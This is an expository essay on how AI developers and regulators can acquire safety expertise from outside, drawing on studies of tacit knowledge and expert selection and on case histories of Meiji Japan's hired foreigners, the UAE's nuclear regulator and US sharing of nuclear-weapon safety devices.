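# How AI developers and regulators acquire safety expertise from outside

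## Why expertise is hard to acquire from outside

AI safety expertise is the knowledge of how to find out what an AI system can do and how it might cause harm, and how to keep it within the limits people set for it. Developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, need this knowledge to decide what to build and release. Regulators, here meaning public bodies that test AI, advise on it or enforce rules about it, need it to judge what developers tell them. The work includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend; evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do; and red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Few people can do this work well on frontier models, the most capable models of the moment, so both developers and regulators look outside their own organizations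 for help.

Expertise can come from outside the organisation, the country or the discipline. A ministry that recruits from a local company goes outside the organisation, and one that recruits an engineer from abroad also goes outside the country. A developer goes outside the discipline of AI safety when it hires a domain specialist, an expert in another field who comes to work on AI risk, such as a virologist who judges whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The distinction matters because these recruits lack different knowledge. The foreign engineer may know frontier models well but not know how a ministry makes decisions, while the virologist has to learn what a language model is.

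An organisation can acquire safety expertise in four ways. It can hire an expert. It can borrow someone who still works elsewhere, either as an occasional adviser or as a secondee, whose employer posts them to the organisation for a time. It can contract out a piece of work, such as a red-team exercise that ends in a report, but the people who did the work stay with the contractor. It can also train people who are not yet experts, which is slow and requires someone to teach them. All four cost money, but a well-funded organisation can still fail at any of them.

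### Knowledge that documents do not carry

Explicit knowledge is what one person can write down and another can use by reading it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by working with someone who has it, because documents do not capture it. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who put it most famously in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong theory of how they balance and still be able to ride.

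People can teach skills without being able to put everything they know into words. Polanyi argued that instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. Analysis such as motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but a person who has learned every fragment must still find the knack of putting them together. Similarly, a medical textbook's list of symptoms is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

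Evaluating an AI model is much like diagnosis in this respect. A model that fails a test of hacking skill may lack the skill, or it may have failed because a tool in the test environment was broken or the instructions were poor. Readers can learn which test to run from a published method, but learning to notice when a score of zero looks wrong takes experience running many tests.

The classic evidence that this matters for technical work comes from lasers. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at a much higher gas pressure than anyone else had managed. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were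 trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports what their staff said in long interviews. Collins later interviewed staff at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited the question because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by having someone move between the two. Of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, four involved a longer stay, such as a fellowship or student placement. In two cases people tried to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Visits also often failed at first, and the visitors had to return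 or phone again. How many visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the skill it already had.

Some of these failures came from deliberate concealment. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article always gives enough detail to prove the work was done, but never enough for others to repeat it. Hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which seemed open but revealed little because visitors rarely knew what to ask. The universities saw one another as rivals and hardly cooperated. The most helpful British source was a government laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon, which was far enough ahead not to fear competition.

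Other failures were unintentional, because the source laboratories did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and a scientist from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of previous experience. In another case, a source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimated that it spent perhaps six months and £2,000 trying. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

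These two causes call for different remedies. A contract or a law can oblige a company to disclose what it is hiding, though this hardly applies when the secret belongs to a state, as with nuclear-weapon safety devices. But staff cannot be obliged to disclose knowledge they don't realize they have. To acquire it, the learner has to spend time with the people who do the work, which is an argument for hiring and secondment over buying a report. The failed go-betweens are also evidence against saving money by taking on a consultant who has read everything about evaluations but never run one.

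The laser study may apply only partly to AI. Collins conceded that lasers were probably an unusually good case for the thesis, since the field was new and the work experimental. A larger share of AI safety work than of laser-building is also explicit. A drawing of a laser can omit the inductance that makes it work, whereas a complete code repository contains every setting, and a regulator can run a developer's test suite on its own machines without meeting anyone. But the code does not convey the judgement about which tests to run and when to distrust the results, and such judgement can spread very slowly. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, roughly a measure of how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates. Western scientists first repeated them in the summer of 1999, some twenty years later,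 and Collins attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### What an organisation must already know

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compared science to "learning a language or culture". The comparison suggests why some of the laser-builders needed fewer visits than others. Hearing many words is not enough to learn a language, because a word is a label for a concept the learner must already have. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, took that point from psychology and applied it to firms. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. The definition can be adapted to a public body by replacing the commercial ends with the body's duties.

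According to one theory of memory, people store new facts by linking them to concepts they already hold, so those with more concepts, and more connections between them, learn new material more easily. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never learned a programming language, in part because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. Brief exposure to earlier material is not enough to help with later learning; people have to learn it thoroughly, through effort and practice.

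An organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its members' knowledge. A regulator might hire one excellent evaluator to read the research and explain it to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal call such a person a gatekeeper, and they warn that the arrangement works only as far as the colleagues can follow the explanation. It works worst when a field is changing quickly and nobody can predict which part of the organisation will need a given piece of information, which is largely true of AI. They advise that, in those conditions, a fairly broad range of staff should be in touch with the outside world.

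"Absorptive Capacity" (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm can buy the ability to use outside knowledge by hiring, engaging consultants or acquiring another company, but only to a limited extent when the new knowledge has to fit with the firm's other work. Much of what a newcomer needs to know is specific to the organization, such as its routines, its odd requirements and who knows what. A good deal of this is tacit, and people learn it only by working there. Tacit knowledge therefore makes the exchange hard for both sides. The regulator lacks the alignment researcher's feel for models, and the researcher arrives without the regulator's feel for what will count as evidence and who has to agree before anything happens.

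Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which they call lockout. The firm can no longer recognize signs that the field has become important, and each year away makes returning more expensive because new knowledge builds on old. They also point out that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to see the value of having it. The problem is worse in AI because old knowledge also loses its value quickly.

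The idea of lockout deserves some caution. The psychology concerns individual learners, and Cohen and Levinthal tested firms only indirectly, by looking at whether spending on research and development responds to the incentive to learn. They mostly deduce lockout from the theory. It also seems too strong a claim for governments, which can suddenly decide, after a scandal or a change of minister, to spend heavily on a field they had ignored. But a government that does so must then choose people before it employs anyone who can tell whether they are any good.

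### Telling a real expert from a false one

A buyer of expertise may be unable to tell real experts from false ones. This selection problem is old. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anybody can tell a true doctor from an impostor. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, a post by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong, argues that some people probably know which orders from a president would efficiently raise economic output, but the president cannot pick them out from the millions who claim to know, many of them sincerely. Money does not help a buyer who cannot tell real experts from false ones. Perhaps nobody knows how to do what the president wants, but the point about buying holds in any market where real and false experts both offer their services and look alike to the customer.

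The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice, without becoming an expert, could be justified in trusting one putative expert over a rival. Experts support their conclusions with what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which the novice cannot check, so the novice must look for indirect signs. An employer deciding whom to hire relies on much the same signs, and nearly all of them are weaker in a young field with few settled results.

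A novice who cannot assess the arguments in a debate can still notice that one speaker answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a real though inconclusive indicator of expertise. Quickness and fluency are much weaker indicators, because debaters and coached witnesses can acquire them without the knowledge. Answering objections is a less reliable indicator in AI safety, where little evidence is decisive. A practised speaker can find some reply to almost anything, the novice cannot tell a reply from a refutation, and an honest expert will often have to say that nobody knows.

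On Goldman's account, a credential records other experts' agreement that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they regard as fundamental. It is therefore only as good as the certifiers' own knowledge. Goldman cites a critique of the mental health professions by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which argued that practitioners with plenty of credentials had doubtful expertise. Credentials show little in a field where experts still disagree about which methods are fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do machine learning research, but it doesn't show that they have safety expertise. Employers tend to fall back on where a candidate has worked before, but whoever hired the candidate there faced the same problem.

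A novice might instead count heads, and here Goldman supplies some mathematics. Let H be the claim in dispute, and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. How far this should move a listener depends on the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the listener should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

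If Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the second ratio are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether or not H is true. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y was more likely to agree if X was right, for example because Y ran a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning. A thousand people who simply follow one expert therefore add no evidence beyond that expert's opinion. Small, young fields are prone to this problem because many of their members learned from the same few people and read the same few papers, and an outsider can't easily tell which members checked a claim before agreeing with it.

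An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A regulator can ask who pays a candidate, but acting on the answer is harder in AI. Much of the experience with frontier models is inside the companies that sell them, so a rule against anyone with an interest would exclude many of the most valuable experts. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, such as overstating results to attract funding, because consulting another expert would not correct for it.

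That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them despite lacking the expertise to check an answer when it is given, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be plain to everybody later. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something about the subject. Similarly, a customer who can't repair a car can see that it starts after a mechanic has fixed it.

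Some predictions in AI safety can be checked quickly, such as a red-teamer's claim that a model's safeguards will be broken within a day, but nobody can yet check whether a training method that keeps today's models honest will still do so for far more capable ones. A novice can therefore use track records to identify good red-teamers sooner than good alignment theorists, but would go beyond the evidence by treating skill at red-teaming as proof of judgement about alignment theory. Employers can also set candidates a task, whereas Goldman's novice can often only listen. But someone has to mark the task, so it helps most when the employer can tell without expertise whether the candidate succeeded.

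Goldman's conclusion is moderately hopeful. Once a novice has verified a few experts by their track records, those experts can vouch for others, including people they have trained, so the novice can justifiably trust more experts.

### A worked example, with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how valuable those first verified experts are. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a new AI safety team and 100 of them (5%) can do the work. An interviewer with no expertise passes 80% of the able applicants and 30% of the rest, who have learned the vocabulary and speak confidently. That means 80 able people and 570 others pass, so about 12% of the 650 who pass can do the work.

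An expert interviewer who was no better than the novice at recognizing able applicants would also pass 80% of them, but might pass only 5% of the rest. Then 80 able people and 95 others would pass, so about 46% of those who passed would be able. A team that hired at random from those who passed would need about eight hires, on average, to get one able person if the novice interviewed, and about two if the expert did. The first good hire is therefore the most expensive, and it makes every later hire more valuable by improving the odds that the person is good.

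By the same arithmetic, the novice's first hire has roughly a seven in eight chance of not being an expert. If the organisation then puts such a person in charge of interviews, its later hires may be no better than before, even though its managers believe an expert is choosing them.

Several novices interviewing separately can match one expert in the share of able people among those they pass, but only if their mistakes are independent, for the reason Goldman gives. If two novices must both approve an applicant, they pass 64 of the able applicants and 171 of the rest, so 27% of those who pass are able. With three novices the share reaches 50%, slightly better than the expert's, though the panel now rejects almost half of the able applicants. If the three are civil servants who have read the same briefing and fall for the same jargon, they will make mostly the same mistakes, and the share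 will stay near 12%.

There is more opinion than data on how much an interviewer needs to know. *Do not hand off what you cannot pick up*, a memo by Oliver Habryka for the staff of Lightcone Infrastructure, a small non-profit, argues that managers should delegate only tasks they could do themselves, however slowly, because a manager who does not know what good work looks like will most likely choose someone incompetent. A reader commented that to hire reliably at the 90th percentile of a skill, somebody on the hiring side should be at about the 75th, and that the 25th is enough to keep out complete charlatans. These figures are a rule of thumb with no study behind them. Other readers objected that doing a job and judging other people's work are separate skills, and that great salespeople often make bad sales managers. The objection is fair, but it shows only that being good at a job is not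 enough to judge others' work. The memo still seems right that someone with no skill at the job cannot judge it.

If a little knowledge makes an organisation much better at selection, it can start improving its choices before it hires its first permanent expert. It can train a few of its own staff to spot obvious frauds. It can also borrow an expert for a few months to sit on interview panels. This may do more lasting good than having the expert run tests, because the people chosen will still be there after the expert leaves. Someone must still choose that expert, and a novice's best guide is a record of predictions or repairs whose results anyone can check.

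## Governments that hired foreign experts: Meiji Japan and the nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates

Japan and the United Arab Emirates both hired foreign experts whom they planned to replace with their own citizens. Japan began after 1868, when a new government ruling in the name of the Emperor Meiji set out to acquire Western industry. The Emirates began in 2008, when it started building a nuclear regulator but had no nuclear power stations. Both governments had to choose experts before they had many of their own, but even a novice could check some of the results in these fields. Trains already ran in Britain, and reactors had operated for decades in the countries that supplied the Emirates' first inspectors.

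### Japan's hired foreigners

The Japanese called the foreign experts they employed in the Meiji era *oyatoi gaikokujin*, or hired foreigners. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, report that the government hired 2,400 of them as instructors or advisers, who supplied 9,506 person-years of training. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, merged two registers and counted 2,936 people, including those who worked for private firms. Of those hired by 1890, 42% were British, and most of the rest were American, French, Chinese or German. Contracts usually ran for two or three years, and the average stay was about three.

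The largest employer of foreigners was the Ministry of Public Works, which ran railways, shipyards, lighthouses, mines and telegraphs. The government set it up in 1870, partly on the advice of Edmund Morel, a foreigner hired as chief engineer of the railways. By Uemura's count, the ministry took on about 670 foreigners, roughly 40% of all foreigners in public service, and nearly three-quarters of them were British.

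About half of the ministry's Western employees were skilled workers rather than engineers. Uemura describes such workers as people who had learned on the job by watching and copying, so Japan began by buying tacit knowledge. Skilled workers were the largest group until about 1880, but engineers outnumbered them from 1883, and teachers became the largest single occupation. Uemura tentatively suggests that Japan first needed people to install, run and repair imported machines, and only later needed people with the broader knowledge to choose better ones. The registers are thin after 1880, and many of the teachers taught languages, so the pattern is only a rough guide to how the technology reached Japan.

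The replacements came mainly by two routes. One was the Imperial College of Engineering, founded in 1871 under a young Scottish engineer, Henry Dyer. Its staff taught in English from the manuals of W. J. M. Rankine, Dyer's professor at Glasgow, and sent students on long placements in mines and companies. As students graduated, the Ministry of Public Works gave them the foreigners' jobs.

The other route was study abroad, which went less smoothly. In 1871 the government sent about a hundred officials and students to the West for two years on the Iwakura Mission, and it paid for many others to study overseas. *Educational systems for the training of scientists and engineers in Meiji Japan* records that the government stopped its grants in 1873, when they made up about 18% of the Ministry of Education's budget, and offered loans instead. Some students had not worked hard and others had drifted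 away from the practical subjects the government wanted, so officials evidently found it hard to choose whom to train as experts, just as they had struggled to judge foreign ones.

Even so, Japan replaced its foreign experts. Western financial consultants and technicians, for example, numbered in double figures through the 1870s, but only two remained in 1889 and none in 1893. The system formally ended in 1899, along with the treaty rights that had exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

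### What the foreigners cost

Uemura puts the foreign experts' average pay at about 180 yen a month, with engineers earning 310 and the Foreign Ministry's advisers 439. Skilled Western workers in Japan earned 6 to 13 times as much as a Japanese stonemason. British workers on a French railway in the 1840s, or in a Norwegian textile mill in the 1860s, earned only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the locals.

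*Foreign Engineers Employed by Meiji Japanese Government* (2020) argues that Japan paid its foreign engineers the going rate in an international market. The public works departments of British India paid ordinary engineers the equivalent of 300 to 500 yen a month and senior ones over 1,000, and still could not fill their posts. The average in Japan was 310 yen, at the bottom of that scale. Foreign engineers earned so much more than local workers mostly because local wages were low.

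Juhász and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by H. J. Jones, put the cost of Japan's hired foreigners at about 2% of government spending in 1876. A widely repeated figure for 1874 puts the cost of 520 foreigners at 2.272 million yen, or 33.7% of the national budget. That percentage cannot be right, because it implies a budget of only 6.7 million yen, and the *Online Appendix* to the Juhász study gives government revenue as 83.1 million yen in 1884. The 33.7% is probably a share of something much smaller, such as one ministry's budget. The 2.272 million yen also looks high, because 520 people on the ministries' average pay of about 210 yen a month would have earned about 1.3 million yen a year. It either covers more than salaries or is also wrong.

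The cost of foreign experts fell very unevenly across the government. According to Jones's figures, foreigners accounted for two-thirds of the public works budget in 1879. The state as a whole could easily afford them, but the ministry that depended on them most had a strong reason to train their replacements.

### Books or people

A translated book could teach anyone who could read, including people who never met a foreign instructor. Juhász and colleagues argue that translation explains why Japan industrialised when other poor countries did not. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages, counting works on applied science, industry, technology, commerce and agriculture. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while just 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese readers were then little better off than other readers outside Europe. By 1890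 they had more technical books than readers of any language except English and French.

The translators first needed words for things like the telegraph and the steam engine, which had no names in Japanese. They had to agree on the new terms so that a reader of one book could follow the next. A government institute published an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a far larger one followed in 1871. The translators built terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. For example, *denshin*, the word for telegraph, joins the characters for "electric" and "message". The number of new words entering Japanese rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000. The total number of Western technical books translated since 1500 rose from 8 in 1860 to 608 by 1900.

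Government employees made up 74% of the translators the researchers could identify for 1870 to 1885. This supports their view that the state had to pay for translation, since private translators could not stop rivals from paraphrasing their work. But *Translating Technology in Japan's Meiji Enlightenment, 1870–1879* reports that although the government often led, many translators published on their own initiative, helped by cheap printing and a ready market for books.

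To test whether the books mattered, the researchers asked which industries had most to gain from them. They compared the wording of English-language manuals for each industry with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (m · p) / (|m| |p|)

Here m and p are lists of numbers recording how heavily the manuals and the patents use each word. The result is 1 if the two use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Textile manuals score high because they often mention spinning machines and steam engines, as the patents do, while charcoal-making scores low. The researchers then compared these scores with the growth of each industry's exports between 1880 and 1910, in Japan and elsewhere.

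In Japan, when an industry's score was one standard deviation higher, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. The link appeared only after 1890, once the books existed. A weaker link appeared in regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, but on average there was none elsewhere. This is good evidence against explanations such as tax reform or the opening of trade, which would not obviously have favoured spinners over charcoal-makers.

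It is weaker evidence that books did more than people. Engineers who had studied British methods under British teachers would have helped the same industries at about the same time. Juhász and colleagues point out that the hiring of foreigners peaked by 1875, well before manufactured exports took off in the mid-1880s. But a student who entered Dyer's college in 1875 would have been running machinery in the 1880s, so one would expect a delay of that length if teaching mattered too. They also cite research finding that cotton mills in the 1890s were more productive if they had at least one college-educated engineer. Their measure leaves out tacit knowledge by design, so it cannot show how much of it the foreigners passed on.

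The history of Japan's cotton industry suggests that foreign experts and translated books worked together. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who established the country's first cotton mill, relied on an English book. He could read Dutch but not English, so a translator spent a year putting it into Dutch. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord had hired Ishikawa as an adviser. Later, large mills set up their own schools for workers and taught from translated catalogues and instructions issued by Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machines. Most likely, foreign experts did more to get the first works running and train the first engineers, while books did more to spread what those engineers knew to firms that never employed a foreigner. Translation alone was not enough, because Japan also needed people who could read the books and absorb what they taught. Elementary schools helped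 supply them, with about 91% of boys and 72% of girls enrolled by 1890.

### A nuclear regulator staffed from abroad

The Emirates did not need translation, because its regulator worked with English-language rules and English-speaking experts, but it had little time. A law of September 2009 created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, or FANR. Three months later the state's nuclear company announced that a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation would build four reactors, and a year after that the company applied for a construction licence.

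FANR's first director general, William Travers, came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. According to MEED's *William Travers* (2013), he started there as a radiological physicist and was its executive director for operations from 1998 to 2004. He began work on the Emirati regulator in 2008, before the law existed. By law, the board above him consisted entirely of Emiratis and had to approve the final safety evaluations. Emiratis therefore made the final decisions on licences from the start, though they depended on foreigners to explain the evidence.

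In December 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, sent 13 senior regulators to review the UAE's new Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) describes a staff of 128, with many vacancies and a core of highly experienced expatriates. The reviewers considered the staff adequate in number and highly competent. They saw the expatriates as a solution for the time being, but called the high proportion of them "also a vulnerability" and warned FANR against depending too much on a few individuals. They suggested targets for developing Emirati staff at a pace that would not endanger safety. They did not want FANR to replace every foreigner, because they considered access to foreign expertise valuable in itself.

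FANR hired both senior experts and young Emiratis it intended to train. The experts, mostly from countries with long-established regulators, tutored the recruits in a formal programme that included how to interpret American regulatory guides. Outside FANR, 166 students were on a joint education programme in the Emirates and abroad. In return, they owed five years' work to either the regulator or the nuclear company, on comparable terms. The IAEA team praised this arrangement for letting both organisations build up staff. It also stopped the company from simply outbidding the regulator for new graduates, which is a problem for any public body that oversees a rich industry.

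Progress was slow at first. When Christer Viktorsson, a nuclear physicist, succeeded Travers in 2015, he said the country still had to do more to encourage Emiratis to become nuclear engineers, as The National reported in *More Emiratis needed for UAE nuclear industry, says new chief*. FANR also ran a one-year course for engineers and physicists, but the third batch had only seven graduates, according to Gulf News' *Third batch of engineers, physicists complete one-year intensive development programme*.

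The foreign share of staff has nevertheless fallen considerably. Emiratis made up 66% of 241 employees in 2018, according to Emirates 24/7, and 74% of 248 in 2022, according to TRENDS MENA. Rasheed's *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis* reports a share of 76% of 254 employees, given at a briefing on the results for 2024. These percentages imply about 82 foreign employees in 2018, 64 in 2022 and 61 in the latest count, so the decline has slowed.

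Two figures suggest that the regulator's technical core is no longer mostly foreign. Khaleej Times reported that Emiratis made up 70% of the experts on the team that carried out 120 inspections and reviewed a 14,000-page application for the third reactor's operating licence. By February 2026 they were 78% of the nuclear inspectors, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). Both figures are better evidence about technical staff than figures for the whole workforce, which include office staff, but neither shows who makes the hardest technical judgements.

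### Whether the regulator imported its suppliers' assumptions

A regulator that takes its people and rules from countries that build and sell reactors may also adopt their ideas of what can go wrong. FANR's regulations drew heavily on IAEA guidance and American rules, and the IAEA team noted that the similarity between Korean and American rules had helped FANR assemble a full set quickly. Its instructions to reviewers referred to the NRC's standard review plan, though FANR's requirements took precedence where they differed. FANR also used the Korean regulator's safety evaluations of the two Korean reactors that served as the model for the Emirati ones, partly so that its reviewers could concentrate on matters specific to the Emirates. If the Korean regulator had missed a flaw in the shared design, FANR might well have missed it too.

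Some features of the arrangement reduced this danger. The reactors were Korean, but the director general was American and the senior staff came from several countries. Contractors in three consortia, whose members included Finland's VTT research centre, did half of the construction licence review, about 18 person-years. FANR required bidders to declare conflicts of interest, and its own senior staff assessed the contractors' work and took responsibility for the final reports. The IAEA team accepted so much contracting only because it judged FANR to be an "intelligent customer", able to assess what it was buying. FANR owed much of that ability to its expatriate staff.

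But the IAEA's approval is less independent than it looks. The team measured FANR against IAEA standards, which Emirati law already required FANR to take into account, and its members included a Korean and an American. Such a review can show that a regulator has applied the international approach well. It adds little evidence that the approach is sound, by Goldman's reasoning about experts who agree because they learned from the same source.

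The reviewers worried more about pressure from within the Emirates. The nuclear company wanted to pour its first concrete in July 2012, and they asked whether FANR could build its capacity in time and how others would react if it caused a delay. FANR's managers were certain they would not compromise safety to meet the timetable. The reviewers also found weaknesses outside nuclear power. They expected medicine to account for about 95% of the public's exposure to man-made radiation, yet FANR had recently approved a radiotherapy machine before anyone had inspected the site. The urgency of the reactor programme probably explains this better than the origin of the staff does, but the lapse shows that a regulator can hire excellent experts and still be weak in areas they were not hired to cover.

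The objection is therefore partly valid as a warning about shared blind spots. It would be more persuasive if the Emirates had had a better alternative, but novices writing rules from scratch would surely have missed more.

### What made replacement possible

Both governments hired experts in fields where knowledge had largely settled. Japan spent the decades after 1880 mastering methods that British inventors had patented before 1852. Such a delay was not unusual, as Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. What Dyer's students learned from Rankine was still useful when they were senior enough to replace their teachers. An Emirati who learned to review a reactor in 2011 could likewise expect to use most of that training on the later units. Someone who spends five years learning to evaluate frontier AI models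 cannot expect the same, because the models and the tests will have changed several times.

Meiji Japan and the UAE also found foreigners willing to sell them expertise. Uemura found that the number of foreigners working in Japan closely followed the value of their pay in pounds, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.80 if news of pay took a year to reach Europe. When silver lost value and Japanese salaries bought fewer pounds, fewer foreigners came. Companies that sold machinery had their own reason to explain how it worked. Korea had a similar reason to help the UAE. Five months after the Korean group won the contract, Korea's nuclear safety institute signed an agreement to train and advise FANR's staff. The NRC signed its own agreement that August. An AI regulator may be able to match the salaries, where nationality rules let it hire from abroad, but it cannot count on such help from companies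 that regard their methods as trade secrets.

Finally, both countries had years to learn. Japan employed foreigners for three decades after 1868. In the Emirates, Hamad Al Kaabi, the country's long-serving representative at the IAEA, did not take over as director general of FANR until June 2026, as Madhyamam's *UAE appoints Hamed Al Kaabi as nuclear regulator chief* reported. That was almost seventeen years after the law that created FANR, and on the latest figures nearly a quarter of its staff were still foreign.

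## American help with nuclear-weapon safety devices, 1961 to 2007

A government that wants to make its nuclear weapons safer cannot buy foreign expertise as easily as Japan and the Emirates did, because the people who know most about the subject may work for its enemy and their knowledge is largely secret. The United States has still had good reason to share some of this knowledge. A rival's accidental or unauthorised launch could kill millions of Americans, so a device that prevents one protects both countries.

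The two most important kinds of device here are the permissive action link and the environmental sensing device. The first is a coded lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a weapon, even a thief or rogue officer who has taken it. The second keeps a warhead from arming until its sensors detect the conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch, so a warhead that falls off a lorry will not arm.

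In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared some nuclear safety devices and withheld others, even when it wanted to share. Ding's answer depends on how complex the device was and how strong the contact was between the two countries' scientists. If the device is simple, the recipient needs only the idea. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, which people can hardly teach without revealing something about the weapon the device protects. Each side must therefore trust the other before the teaching starts, and Ding argues that this trust comes from earlier contact.

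Ding tests the argument on four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

| Recipient | Complexity of the device | Contact between scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Low | Weak | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | High | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | High | Weak | Withheld, though the United States gave basic protection |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | High | Strong | Shared |

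### The Soviet Union and the idea of a lock

From 1961 to 1963, a period that included the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet weapons scientists had very little contact. The United States was starting to put coded locks on its own nuclear weapons and wanted the Soviet Union to do the same. An American official described the locks in a public speech, and Americans also passed on the idea at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of informal meetings where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to avoid nuclear war. According to Ding, this was enough because Soviet engineers could design their own lock once they knew what it was for.

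The idea was obvious, but by sharing it the Americans also told their rivals that they had found it workable and worth the trouble, which is useful to an engineer deciding what to attempt. They could do this without handing over drawings, so they gave away almost nothing about their warheads.

### China's request and Washington's refusal

In the early 1980s, Chinese weapons scientists asked Harold Agnew for help with coded locks when he visited their test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Agnew was a former director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials turned it down because they said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal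 very short-sighted.

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what followed. In Ding's case, which begins in 1990, Americans made nine visits. The first visit that Hecker describes was in June 1990, when five people toured Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Two were weapons scientists, and the other three had links to American intelligence analysis. The Chinese knew this and let them in anyway. Agnew had also brought rock samples home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of a test. The visitors came both to build trust and to gather intelligence, and neither side could be sure which purpose mattered more.

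In 1994 Hecker and colleagues concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked two features that make an accidental nuclear explosion less likely: explosives that are hard to set off by mistake, and a design that gives no significant nuclear yield if the explosive detonates at a single point. Hecker's hosts that October were particularly interested in working together on such built-in safety. But because both features are part of the warhead's design, Americans could not have taught the Chinese to build a safer warhead without discussing how one works, as they could have when explaining a fence or an inventory system.

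Hecker therefore wanted to start with ordinary scientific research, which he considered the best way to build trust. The proposal to the Department of Energy put this research first and listed weapon safety among four areas for cooperation. The State Department instead confined the first stage to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised the contacts, partly because they feared Chinese espionage. The programme also brought in civilian laboratories on both sides. Hecker writes that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists as a result.

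The programme's joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the United States and China spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting and accounting for nuclear materials. But they were a long way from discussing the inside of a warhead. According to Ding, their glossary of technical terms was still under review in 1998, so the scientists did not yet have the kind of agreed vocabulary that Japan's translators had needed before they could teach anyone about steam engines.

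A House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox first investigated the transfer of missile and space technology, then widened its inquiry to Chinese spying at the weapons laboratories. Its report, issued in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. The press focused on Los Alamos, and the plans for closer cooperation collapsed.

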